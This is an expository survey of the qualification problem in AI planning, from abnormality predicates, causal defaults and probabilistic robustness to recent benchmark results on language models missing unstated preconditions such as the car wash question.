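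In S₀, block A is on the table, A and B are clear, and Robbie has glue. Let S₁ be the situation after Robbie glues A. We expect Robbie to be able to move or glue A in S₀, but to be unable to move it in S₁.

If there is no abnormality in S₀, the gluing works, so A is glued down in S₁ and Ab(Movable(A), S₁) is true. There must therefore be at least one abnormality, in S₀ or in S₁. But we could also suppose that A is already immovable in S₀, for no particular reason. Gluing is then impossible, because it requires a block with nothing wrong with it, so the axiom about the effect of gluing does not apply and A can be free in S₁.

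| | Expected model | Anomalous model |
|---|---|---|
| The one abnormality | A is immovable in S₁ | A is immovable in S₀ |
| Can Robbie move A in S₀? | Yes | No |
| Can Robbie glue A in S₀? | Yes | No |
| Can Robbie move A in S₁? | No | Yes |

Both models are minimal, because each has one abnormality and every model has at least one. Two more anomalous models are also minimal, one in which the gripper is broken in S₀ and one in which the glue is unusable. Circumscription does not rule out any of the four, just as it did not rule out either A or B as the only block. Gluing fails without any cause in three of these models, so Robbie cannot conclude that it will work.

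The problem also affects plans that don't involve gluing. In the situation calculus, the axioms describe the hypothetical situation S₁ whether or not Robbie intends to use the glue. So once the designer has described the gluing action, Robbie can no longer conclude that putting A on B is possible, even if that is all it wants to do. Thielscher notes that there is no action that is possible in every minimal model, "which leaves our robot paralyzed".

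Thielscher's *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996) describes an agent that plans to put a potato in the tailpipe and then start the engine. We would expect the engine not to start, but minimizing abnormalities also allows a model in which the potato turns out to be too heavy to lift and the engine starts. As in the Yale shooting problem, the model avoids a later abnormality that has an explanation, the engine failing because of the blocked tailpipe, by assuming an earlier one that has none.

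### Assuming away only what has no cause

The expected model is better because we can explain its abnormality. Robbie cannot move A in S₁ because it has just glued A down, whereas nothing in the story explains why A would be immovable in S₀. Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, proposed axioms that state the causal connections between actions and changes, so that simple forms of circumscription would be enough. Thielscher also relies on causality, but he minimizes abnormalities that have no known cause, so his robot assumes away only those.

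To do this, he treats an abnormality as a fluent, so an action can make it true and it then persists like any other fluent. The second argument of Ab now records the cause, so Ab(Movable(A), Glued) means that A is immovable because of glue. One causal rule makes this fluent true whenever A becomes glued to the table, and another makes it false when A comes loose. Outside causes unknown to the robot can also produce abnormalities. By default, the robot assumes that there are no abnormalities at the start and that no outside cause produces one later.

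This removes the anomalous models. There is no evidence of an abnormality in S₀, so the robot assumes there is none, and the gluing works. The glue then causes the abnormality in S₁. The defaults rule out only abnormalities that no action has caused, so supposing an earlier fault no longer allows more defaults to hold. All the defaults can hold together, and they yield the three expected predictions. If Robbie glues A, moves some other blocks and then comes back, A is still stuck.

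The method requires a solution to the frame problem, because the abnormality has to persist. It also requires a solution to the ramification problem, because the abnormality is an indirect effect of gluing.

Shoham's rule of preferring exceptions that occur as late as possible also gives the right answer about the glue, but Thielscher argues that it fails when an action has an uncertain outcome. In an example from Erik Sandewall, a driver parks in an area where someone goes around putting potatoes in tailpipes. After the driver has waited for a while, there may or may not be a potato in the car's tailpipe. Shoham's method rules out any obstacle that cannot be proved, so it predicts that the car will start. Thielscher's theory does not predict this, because it treats the potato as a possible effect of waiting, which the defaults do not cover. This seems right, because in this area a potato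 is no longer unlikely enough to ignore.

### Impossible, ineffective or just unlucky

So far, every obstacle has made an action impossible. Thielscher calls this a strong qualification, following a distinction that Gelfond, Lifschitz and Rabinov drew in 1991. A block that is stuck to the table cannot be moved, and a robot with a broken gripper cannot glue one. When an action has a weak qualification, the robot can carry it out, but the action does not have its usual effect. For example, a slippery block that Robbie picks up may fall onto the table before it reaches its destination.

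The two kinds belong in different places in the model. A strong qualification appears in the axiom that says when an action is possible, and a weak one in the axiom that says what the action does. The revised effect of moving block u onto block w is roughly:

- If the move is possible and u is transportable as normal, u ends up on w.
- If the move is possible and there is something abnormal about transporting u, it ends up on the table.

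Suppose A is on B and Robbie moves A to C. By default, the robot predicts that A will be on C. If it then looks and A is not there, the axioms imply that something was abnormal about transporting A, and that A is on the table.

All this depends on Robbie looking. Without the observation, the default stands, and the robot will continue its plan as if A were on C. Weak qualifications make such silent failures easy because the robot can carry out the action and nothing stops it, as in copying photographs to an unmounted disk.

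Whether a qualification is weak depends on what happens in the world, not on whether the agent notices the failure. A backup disk that fills up halfway through is a weak qualification, but the failure is not silent, because the agent notices it. A strong qualification can also go unnoticed. If Robbie's gripper has lost power and no sensor detects this, the robot may carry on with a plan whose first step never happened.

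Thielscher treats accidents separately from lasting causes of failure because accidents do not normally recur. A robot that drops a slippery block will probably drop it again, but it can also drop an ordinary block once by accident. If the robot Robbie tries to move block A and then finds it on the table, an accident is the preferred explanation under the theory, so Robbie can expect a second attempt to work. If A ends up on the table again, two accidents in a row are less plausible than a slippery block, so Robbie concludes that A cannot be transported. This preference depends on how many accidents Robbie would have to assume, so Thielscher had to extend an existing logic of priorities among defaults to express it.

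Strong qualifications also leave the robot to explain why an action failed. If Robbie fails to move A, it follows only that something is wrong with either the block or the gripper. A designer who knows that the blocks are well made can give priority to the gripper as an explanation.

Sometimes none of the available explanations fits. In an example from the 1996 paper, an engine does not start, the driver waits, and the engine then starts on the second attempt. In this model, waiting has no effect and an obstacle persists unless an action removes it, so any obstacle that explains the first failure would also have prevented the second attempt from succeeding. Thielscher calls this a "miraculous" disqualification. The theory remains consistent because it allows an action to fail without a reason, but only when no other explanation is possible. He takes such cases as proof that we do not know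 everything about the world.

### Deriving obstacles from general laws

Ginsberg and Smith objected to abnormality predicates for a different reason. Somebody has to write the rules that define when an action is abnormal, and these rules quickly become complicated. One rule might be that a block cannot move to a place occupied by another block. But suppose blocks A and B are joined by a rod. If the robot moves A to where B is, B moves out of the way, so the rule needs an exception for connected blocks. If a third block, C, is just beyond B, then B has nowhere to go, and the exception needs its own exception. The number of obstacles also grows with the number of blocks. With 100 separate blocks, each block cannot move to the 99 places occupied by the others, which makes 9,900 facts to record.

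They proposed deriving the obstacles from general laws about the domain, which they call domain constraints. One such law is that two objects cannot be in the same place. For each action, the designer specifies which laws can block it. The program works out the result of the action as if those laws did not exist, then checks whether the result violates any of them. If it does, the action is impossible.

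In the dumbbell example, the program moves A to B's place, and the rod carries B to the next place along. If that place is empty, the move is possible. If C is there, the move is impossible because B and C would be in the same place. The law that no two objects can be in the same place covers both cases, so the designer does not have to think of either in advance. The program constructs the result anyway, so checking that nothing blocks the action takes almost no extra time.

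For the car, the law is that an engine cannot run while its exhaust is blocked. But this law does not determine what happens when somebody turns the key with a potato in the tailpipe. The engine might fail to start, or it might blow the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato in an exhaust nozzle would surely not stop the space shuttle from taking off. So the designer has to specify which laws can block which actions.

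They also admit that some obstacles do not follow from any law in the model. If a robot arm cannot lift a stack of blocks, the designer has to say so explicitly or describe the physics of the arm. They think such cases are rare, because the designer can usually find a general law, such as that heavy objects cannot be moved.

Thielscher objects that this approach narrows the problem. In his view, conditions that follow from domain constraints are ordinary preconditions, which an agent must be able to prove for its plan to be correct. McCarthy was concerned with conditions that an agent may assume without proof. The distinction matters because an agent that had to prove that the tailpipe was clear would still face the qualification problem.

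However, the objection does not quite fit Ginsberg and Smith's program, which only checks whether the result of an action is consistent with the laws. If its database does not mention the tailpipe, a running engine is consistent with everything in it, so the program predicts that the car will start. In effect, it assumes by default that there is no potato. A more serious limitation is the one Ginsberg and Smith set for themselves at the start, because no law in the model can imply an obstacle that the model cannot express.

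### Counting failures instead of listing obstacles

Tenenberg and Weber argue in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem* that defaults are the wrong tool. A default treats "almost always" as "always", which leads to the lottery paradox. It is reasonable to assume that any given ticket in a large lottery will lose, but together these assumptions imply that no ticket will win, and we know that one will. Similarly, an agent that assumes each morning that its car will start can conclude that the car will always start, and that it has no reason to own battery cables.

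They propose that the agent record how often an action succeeds. In their made-up example, the car starts on 95% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 90% chance of starting twice in a row and an 86% chance of starting three times in a row, so the agent's confidence falls as it looks further ahead. When the agent learns something relevant, it uses the success rate for cases where that condition holds. The car might start on only 70% of attempts in cold weather, and on at most 10% with a potato in the tailpipe.

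The overall success rate already reflects every obstacle, including those nobody has thought of. If the car starts 95% of the time, all the obstacles together account for the other 5%. This partly answers McCarthy's objection to probabilities, because one can count failures without first imagining their causes.

Counting past failures also lets the agent estimate how far to trust a default, which the logic does not. But the resulting rate is reliable only if the present case is like the past ones. A driver who has just moved to the area with the potatoes and has not heard about them will use the wrong rate. The count also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. A backup agent that relies on the copying program's success code will count every copy to an unmounted disk as a success, and will grow more confident in its false assumption that the disk is mounted.

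### What the logic does not provide

With Thielscher's repair, the theory describes precisely how an agent can assume that nothing unusual is in the way and withdraw that assumption when it learns otherwise. Researchers have used the theory to control robots through the programming language FLUX. Thielscher says he solved only the representational part of the problem, and he leaves a computational part open.

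Before an ordinary reasoning program can apply a default, it must check that the default is consistent with everything else it knows. For "nothing is abnormal about starting the car", it must rule out every obstacle in its model, whereas a person turning the key does not think about a potato in the tailpipe. Dennett's robot R2D1 had the same difficulty with irrelevant facts. Thielscher suggests that a solution would need a different kind of program, probably a parallel one, that ignores the rules about an obstacle until some information activates them.

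The logic also does not tell the designer which obstacles to represent. With an abnormality term, a failure caused by an unlisted obstacle will not contradict the model, but the term does not warn the agent about the obstacle. Suppose a line of dried glue runs along the bottom edge of block A, in full view of Robbie's camera. If the model includes glue and a rule that glued blocks are immovable, the robot can withdraw its prediction before it touches the block. Without both, the image does not change the prediction, and the robot will find out only when the block fails to move.

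Good rules don't help if the program never learns the relevant fact. Robbie withdraws its conclusion after learning that A is glued down, but nothing in the axioms makes it look at A. McCarthy wrote that a program would need domain-specific rules of thumb for deciding when to make such assumptions and when to take them back. He also noted that a program that had made a plan this way could either carry it out immediately or first look for more facts that might change it, but he did not say how it should choose.

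## Assumptions accepted, doubted and never thought of

Suppose an agent copies photographs to a backup disk without checking that the disk is mounted. It may have decided to assume that the disk is mounted, it may doubt this and go ahead anyway, or it may never have thought about mounting. The plan looks the same in all three cases, and it fails in the same way if the disk isn't mounted. But the agent can weigh the risk only if it has thought that the disk might not be mounted. This difference matters for whether probability can replace the defaults of logic-based AI.

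### Taking something for granted on purpose

The philosopher Bratman (1992) argued in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that it can be reasonable for an agent to accept a proposition in one context but not in others, and to accept it without believing it. Accepting a proposition here means reasoning and acting as if it were settled.

Bratman starts from what plans do for agents who have limited resources and need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. Such agents settle part of a plan early and fill in the rest as they go, so they need fixed points to reason from. By default, these are their beliefs. But practical pressures can make it reasonable, for one particular purpose, to add something they do not believe or leave out something they do.

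Such pressures should not influence belief. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) quotes Bratman's contrast between belief and acceptance. Belief aims at the truth, does not depend on context, is not normally under voluntary control, and should fit together with the agent's other beliefs. What an agent accepts can vary with context and with practical considerations. Bratman concluded that acceptance is a separate attitude from belief, and it is also more than supposition or pretence.

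In one of his cases, the owner of a construction project has to decide now whether to do all the work at once or in two stages, but the subcontractors can give only a range of costs. To put figures on it, suppose the carpenter's range is $20,000 to $30,000, the plumber's is $10,000 to $16,000, and the owner has $42,000. The midpoints add up to $38,000, which she could afford. But she plans as if both costs will be at the top of their ranges, a total of $46,000, so she splits the work. If she were betting on the final total, she would name a lower figure.

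Her acceptance is reasonable because one possible error is worse than the other. Wrongly expecting high costs would make the work take longer than necessary, but wrongly expecting moderate ones would leave her out of money with the building half finished. Accepting an assumption can also be reasonable because it saves deliberation. An engineer working out where a projectile will land uses Newton's laws, knowing that relativity is more accurate, because the difference will not affect the answer. Acceptance can also help people coordinate. Two people organizing a house move may both plan on the van arriving at eight, whatever they privately expect, because their preparations have to fit together.

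Bratman also describes a soldier who doubts that he will live through the day but plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will. Without that assumption he could not plan at all. The assumption also carries little risk, since if he dies, a different plan for the afternoon would not have helped him.

The backup agent's assumption is riskier than the building owner's. She assumes the unfavourable possibility, so she is covered if it comes true and has money left over if it does not. The agent takes for granted the favourable possibility that the disk is mounted. If it had assumed the disk was not mounted until it saw otherwise, the worst result would have been an unnecessary check.

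Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, doubts that a separate attitude is needed to explain these cases. In his view, the owner believes that very high costs are unlikely but possible, believes that they would put her in deep financial trouble, and wants to avoid that. Those beliefs and goals are enough to explain why she splits the work. He thinks it would even be odd to say that she accepts that costs will soar. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, also makes the distinction between belief and acceptance less clear, by suggesting that the function of belief itself is to coordinate with others.

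A designer of agents can leave this dispute open, because both accounts recommend the same plan. But she needs a record of why the agent is using the high figures. If the agent stores "the work will cost $46,000" in its memory without the reason, and someone later asks it for a forecast, it will give a figure that it chose for caution and never thought likely. An accepted proposition is harmless when the agent states it as a premise and says what it is for, but it becomes a background assumption when the agent carries it into a new plan and no longer treats it as a premise.

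### Doubts the agent can name

Designers often know where a model might be wrong. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) presents a way to plan with such doubts. The designer lists possible preconditions and effects of an action in addition to its ordinary ones, and gives each possible one a probability of being real. If she gives no probability, the method uses one half. In one example, a robot's gripper may have an internal fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls, so the designer adds "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball.

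A completion is a full model in which every one of these doubts has been settled one way or the other. With K possible preconditions and effects, there are 2ᴷ completions. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over the completions Dᵢ in which π succeeds

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions and three facts, p₁, p₂ and p₃:

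```
a₁   may need:        p₁
     makes true:      p₂, p₃

a₂   needs:           p₂
     may make true:   p₃
     may make false:  p₁

start: only p₂ is true      goal: p₃      plan: a₁, then a₂
```

For example, suppose p₁ means that the agent has administrator rights, p₂ that it has a network connection, and p₃ that a backup copy exists. The agent lacks administrator rights. Action a₁ runs a backup program that may need those rights, and action a₂ uploads the folder to a server that might not keep a copy.

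There are three doubts, so there are eight completions. If an action's preconditions do not hold, the method assumes that it changes nothing and the plan continues. The plan therefore fails only if a₁ needs p₁ and a₂ does not produce p₃. The remaining doubt, whether a₂ makes p₁ false, has no effect on the outcome, because nothing after a₂ needs p₁. Each row of this table covers two completions that differ only on that point:

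| Does a₁ need p₁? | Does a₂ produce p₃? | Plan | Probability if all doubts are 50:50 | Probability if a₁ needs p₁ with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Yes | No | Fails | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | Succeeds | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| No | No | Succeeds | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With even odds, the plan succeeds in six of the eight completions, so its robustness is 0.75. If the designer thinks it 90% likely that a₁ needs p₁, the same six completions still succeed, but four of them are now improbable, and robustness falls to 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55.

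These figures depend on the rule that a failed action does no harm. Under the older STRIPS convention, a plan fails if any of its actions cannot be applied. This plan would then succeed only when a₁ does not need p₁, so its robustness would be 0.5 with even odds and 0.1 in the revised case.

Trying again does not help with this kind of doubt. If the gripper has the fault, every attempt to lift a heavy ball will fail, so a robust plan needs a second method that does not share the weakness. In a test with robots loading heavy containers, Nguyen and colleagues gave each manufacturer's robots a 0.7 probability of being unable to do the job. Using robots from k manufacturers gives a 1 − 0.7ᵏ chance of success, which is 0.3 for one manufacturer, 0.51 for two and 0.83 for five. The extra robots have to travel to the containers, and with five manufacturers available, the plan grew from 48 actions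 to 66 when the required robustness rose from 0.3 to 0.4.

The method also assumes that the real world matches one of the completions. A robustness of 0.75 is therefore the probability of success assuming the designer has marked every place where the model could be wrong. If neither the model nor the list of doubts includes mounting, the risk of an unmounted disk does not lower the figure.

### Actions nobody has discovered

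In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) asked what an agent can achieve when it knows there may be options it has not thought of. They started from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. In their version, the agent is aware of only some of the actions, but it can choose a special "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action.

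An agent may be able to express an action in its language without having discovered it. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a mathematician looking for a proof. The proof can be written in English, so it is one of the possible English texts, but the mathematician has not thought of it and is not searching through them one by one.

The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th attempt to explore in a state reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered there and all earlier attempts have failed. How it changes with t depends on the search. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each failed attempt rules out a spot. It falls for a mathematician who becomes less hopeful after a long search. It stays constant if the agent tests possibilities at random.

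What matters is the case of a single missing action. The probability of still not having found it after t attempts is the product

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t))

In one of the paper's examples, D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², and the product simplifies to (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is always above one half. For comparison, with D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) the product is 1/(t + 1), which shrinks towards zero:

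| Attempts | Still undiscovered if D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)² | Still undiscovered if D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

In the left-hand case, an agent that explores forever has only an even chance of finding the missing action, even though it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it brings. If the known action gives a reward of 1 and the missing one gives 3, no method can achieve an expected reward above 2.

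The general result depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … . An agent can learn to act near-optimally if, for any margin ε and any risk δ, there is a time after which its average reward is within ε of the best available, with probability at least 1 − δ. The comparison is with policies that reach their own long-run average within a given time. Halpern and colleagues proved two things:

- If the sum is finite and D(1, t) is below 1 for every t, the agent cannot learn to act near-optimally. There is a constant c such that no algorithm gets within c of the optimal reward in every decision process that fits what the agent knows.
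- If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to act near-optimally, and an algorithm called URMAX does so.

The impossibility result requires at least two known states, at least one undiscovered action, and a maximum reward higher than the known actions can achieve. If there is only one state, the sum of D(j, t) must be finite, where j is the number of undiscovered actions. The result holds even for an agent that knows all the states, the total number of actions, the maximum reward and the effects of every action it is aware of.

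Learning may still take too long to be useful. In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) restate the condition for learning in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The sum of the first T terms D(1, t) must grow at least as fast as a constant multiple of the logarithm of T. Random search through a finite set of movements easily meets this condition, because D(1, t) is then constant. They had a humanoid robot learn to walk, and it found several forward and backward gaits, some unlike human walking.

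URMAX needs the discovery probabilities as an input to decide when to stop exploring, which limits how far the framework applies to unstated conditions. An engineer can calculate these probabilities for a robot's joints, but it is much harder to estimate how likely an hour's thought is to reveal an obstacle that nobody has conceived of.

The undiscovered items are also actions, such as a command that lists the mounted disks, rather than obstacles. Halpern and colleagues regard unknown states as a smaller problem, since an agent can notice that it has entered a new state and keep learning. But an agent whose copying program reports success does not notice that it is in a new state. And because the guarantee concerns a long-run average, the agent could still make serious mistakes along the way, such as deleting the photographs.

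### Does probability dissolve the qualification problem?

A critic of the logical approach may say that the qualification problem arises only because logic has no degrees of belief. An agent that uses probabilities can assign a small probability to a blocked tailpipe, compare the possible loss with the effort of checking, and start the car. It does not have to prove that the tailpipe is clear or assume it by default.

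This is largely right for conditions the agent can name, and robustness is a worked-out version of the idea. The remaining difficulty is computation. Thirty doubts produce more than a billion completions. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which involved satellites taking images, a planner failed to find a plan of robustness 0.7 within its 15-minute limit, although one existed.

McCarthy's reply still applies to conditions the agent cannot name, because the agent has no defined set of cases to assign probabilities to. The statistician Leonard Savage, whom Binmore (2017) credits with inventing Bayesian decision theory, saw this limit himself. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore reports that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world, and complains that later Bayesians proceed as though it were always the rational way to choose.

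A small world is a decision problem whose possibilities one can list in advance. Savage compared his approach to the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposing approach to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son quotes his admission that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess by following the first proverb.

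Planning fails for different reasons in the two examples. The rules of chess determine every possible game, so a player lacks only the time to consider them all, and a faster computer helps. Nobody has rules that determine everything that can happen at a picnic. A family can plan for rain and wasps and still find the meadow closed for a film shoot, which more computing power would not have helped them foresee.

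### "Something else goes wrong"

Adding "something else" to the end of any list makes it complete. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* describes how the philosopher Abner Shimony used this device in the theory of science. His catch-all hypothesis is that none of the hypotheses seriously proposed so far is true, and the list of proposed hypotheses grows as people add new ones. The abnormality predicate is a similar device in logic. With a catch-all, the probabilities add up to one again, so the objection from probability may seem to succeed after all.

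A catch-all does give an agent some guidance. Let q be the probability that something outside the model interferes, and R the plan's robustness within the model. The overall chance of success is then:

(1 − q) × R + q × s

where s is the unknown chance that the plan survives the interference. Since s lies between 0 and 1, the agent can calculate limits. If R is 0.9 and q is 0.05, the chance of success is between 0.855 and 0.905. A rival plan with a robustness of 0.8 has a chance between 0.76 and 0.81, so the agent should choose the first plan whatever the interference turns out to be. If q is 0.2, the ranges are 0.72 to 0.92 and 0.64 to 0.84. They now overlap, and the better plan may be the one that copes better with surprises.

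The agent still needs a value for q. A record of past failures can supply one, as Tenenberg and Weber proposed, if the agent noticed the failures and the present case resembles the past ones. Otherwise q will be vague. Lennertz argues that someone with a vague probability can accept a precise one to make a decision. On that view, the agent also accepts its figure for "something else" in a context, for practical reasons as well as on evidence.

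Sometimes the exact figure does not matter. In Lennertz's example, a person in a $3,000 suede coat thinks the chance of rain is between 10% and 80%, and every value in that range is a reason to take an umbrella. Similarly, if the photographs are irreplaceable, almost any value of q is a reason to keep the original folder for another month, because this protects against many kinds of mishap, including ones the agent cannot describe. Paglieri also allows that, when something very important is at stake, prudence can be a general policy based only on the belief that things go wrong.

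A catch-all is much less useful for deciding what to check. An agent that doubts whether the disk is mounted can list the mounted disks, but "something else may go wrong" does not suggest any particular check. A catch-all also gives the agent little help in interpreting what it sees. Suppose the copy finishes in half the usual time. To judge whether this is a sign of trouble, the agent needs to know how likely a fast copy would be if something were wrong. It can estimate this for an unmounted disk, since the files would go to the main drive, which may be faster than the backup disk, but it has no basis for an estimate for "something else". Savage accepted adding "something else" to a list, but he admitted that probabilities conditional on it would be particularly vague.

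The agent may later think of the missing possibility, and philosophers disagree about how it should then revise its probabilities. The usual Bayesian maxim is to hold fixed whatever the new information does not directly affect. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether this maxim extends to such cases. A natural way to extend it is to give the new possibility some probability and keep the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportions.

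The backup agent shows why this can go wrong. Suppose it expects success in 90% of cases, a full disk in 8% and a permission error in 2%, based on a long record of what the copying program reported. It now learns that disks can be unmounted, and estimates that this happens in 10% of cases. Keeping the proportions would reduce the old figures to 81%, 7.2% and 1.8%. But full disks and permission errors produce messages, so the agent had counted those correctly. It had counted every unmounted disk as a success. It should therefore leave the two errors at 8% and 2% and reduce success to 80%.

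de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesian theory against the charge that it cannot handle new possibilities because it has to rely on defective catch-alls. On her "refinement view", an agent that becomes aware of a possibility divides up one that it already had. This fits the example well, since the agent splits its old category of successful copies into real successes and copies to the wrong drive. But the agent could make this correction only after the idea of an unmounted disk had come to mind, and a rule for revising probabilities does not bring it to mind.

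## Language models that miss an unstated condition

Large language models often recommend a plan that cannot work, even when the question and common knowledge together supply every fact needed to see the problem. The models can usually describe the condition they missed, since unmounted disks, blocked exhausts and most other ordinary obstacles appear in their training text.

### Sorting ten facts

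*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) presents the frame problem as a written exercise. The model plays a city guide who must direct someone to the library. The prompt lists ten facts about the city, including that the mimosa is in bloom, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, the trains are late and a block of flats could collapse at any moment. The model must say which facts affect the route. The prompt then adds that a path near the café has closed and that the user wants to go on to a museum by train, so the model has to revise the route.

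Oka ran 13 models and model variants five times each. ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 60 for qualities such as the choice of relevant facts, consistency and clarity. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average (53.6), followed by ChatGPT-4o (47.0), Gemini 2.0 Flash (44.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (41.0). None of the nine small open models averaged more than 28.

These marks are hard to interpret, because ChatGPT-4o was both the only marker and one of the models being marked. Oka also points out that answering questions about a scenario is not the same as carrying out a task. But the main weakness is that the prompt lists the facts and includes an instruction to sort them. Picking relevant facts from a list of ten is far easier than the relevance problem of Fodor and Dreyfus, which concerns everything a system knows. A good mark shows that a model can sort the facts it is given, but not that it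 would ask whether the library is open, which is not on the list.

### The car wash question

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 leaves out the important condition. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model ten times. Five models answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did. The usual reason given for walking was that the distance is short and walking saves fuel. People make the mistake too. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said "drive".

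The missing condition is an ordinary requirement of the task, not a rare obstacle like the potato in the tailpipe. In a textbook planner, washing the car would have the explicit precondition that the car is at the car wash. The planner would reject a plan to walk there, because walking changes only the person's location and leaves the car at home. A language model has no such description of the actions, so it has to supply the precondition itself.

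Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined how the distance and the precondition combine. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their questions concerned a car wash 100 metres away, a petrol station 50 metres away and, for someone with a flat tyre, a tyre shop 80 metres away, with six wordings of each. The models wrote no reasoning. Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word:

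s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

Six of the seven models had positive scores, meaning they preferred walking, in every wording of the car wash question. These six got only 9 of 108 prompts right across the three scenarios. Li and colleagues count driving as correct in the tyre shop scenario, which is debatable because they elsewhere list driving on a flat tyre as an example of ignoring a constraint. Without that scenario, the six models got 3 of 72 prompts right.

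Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked about getting coffee from a coffee shop at the same distances, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. A model that applied the unstated condition would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, so its score would stay below zero however short the trip. No model behaved like this. In all seven, the car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop score, but from a lower starting point:

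| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Prefers driving for coffee from | Prefers driving to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The relation is roughly s(car wash) = s(coffee) + δ, where δ is a constant between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The need to bring the car therefore counts as only one reason to drive, which a short distance can outweigh, when it should decide the answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to answer the car wash question correctly, but its score also fell with distance. It was correct because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

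These scores describe a model's first inclination. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking even to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, but it might well have reconsidered if it could have written a few sentences. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. But misleading cues such as distance still affect models that can write freely. Li and colleagues also gave 14 models 19 everyday problems of this kind, each with a strong, a medium and a weak version of the misleading cue. The models answered in their own words and were right 70.0% of the time with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one.

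### The right answer for the wrong reason

A model that always recommends driving will pass the car wash test without taking into account where the car is. Perplexity's Sonar, one of the models Wunderlich tested, first recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the extra food pollutes more than a short drive. In ten further runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

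To detect such cases, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the better choice, because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch. Human raters confirmed the preferred answer to every question. Li and colleagues then measured how often each model chose the option the constraint calls for, both when the constraint applied and when it did not. The difference between the two rates is 100 percentage points for a model that always responds correctly to the constraint and zero for one that always says "drive".

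| | Constraint applies | Constraint absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings determined which questions stayed in the test. All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint but applied an absent one in nearly a fifth of its answers. An agent that makes this error takes unnecessary precautions, which usually do less harm than a failed plan, although an agent that treated every possible obstacle as real would never act.

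The models missed real constraints mostly when something had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. They chose correctly in 73% of these cases, against at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 was right on 47% of such questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on all of them.

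IBM's Marina Danilevsky says the original car wash question no longer works as a test because models have learned it from the internet. New wordings like these are a fairer test, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that the question's fame may have raised scores on them too.

### Side effects in the kitchen

A single question can test whether a model supplies one missing condition, but a longer plan also requires the model to keep track of what its earlier steps have done. The cooking benchmark *SIMMER* (June 2026) uses a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. Each of six models wrote a complete plan for each of 100 recipes, listing actions such as taking a knife and putting lettuce on a board. The simulator then carried out each plan and recorded blocked actions and silent failures.

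The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced 17 plans without an error, and the other five produced between 0 and 13. At least 66% of each model's plans contained a blocked action, though some of these actions broke rules specific to the simulator, such as that the agent can hold only one object at a time. Silent failures, which *SIMMER* calls latent, occurred in 29% of Claude Opus 4.6's plans and 56% of GPT-5.4's, with the other models in between. Most of these failures were irreversible.

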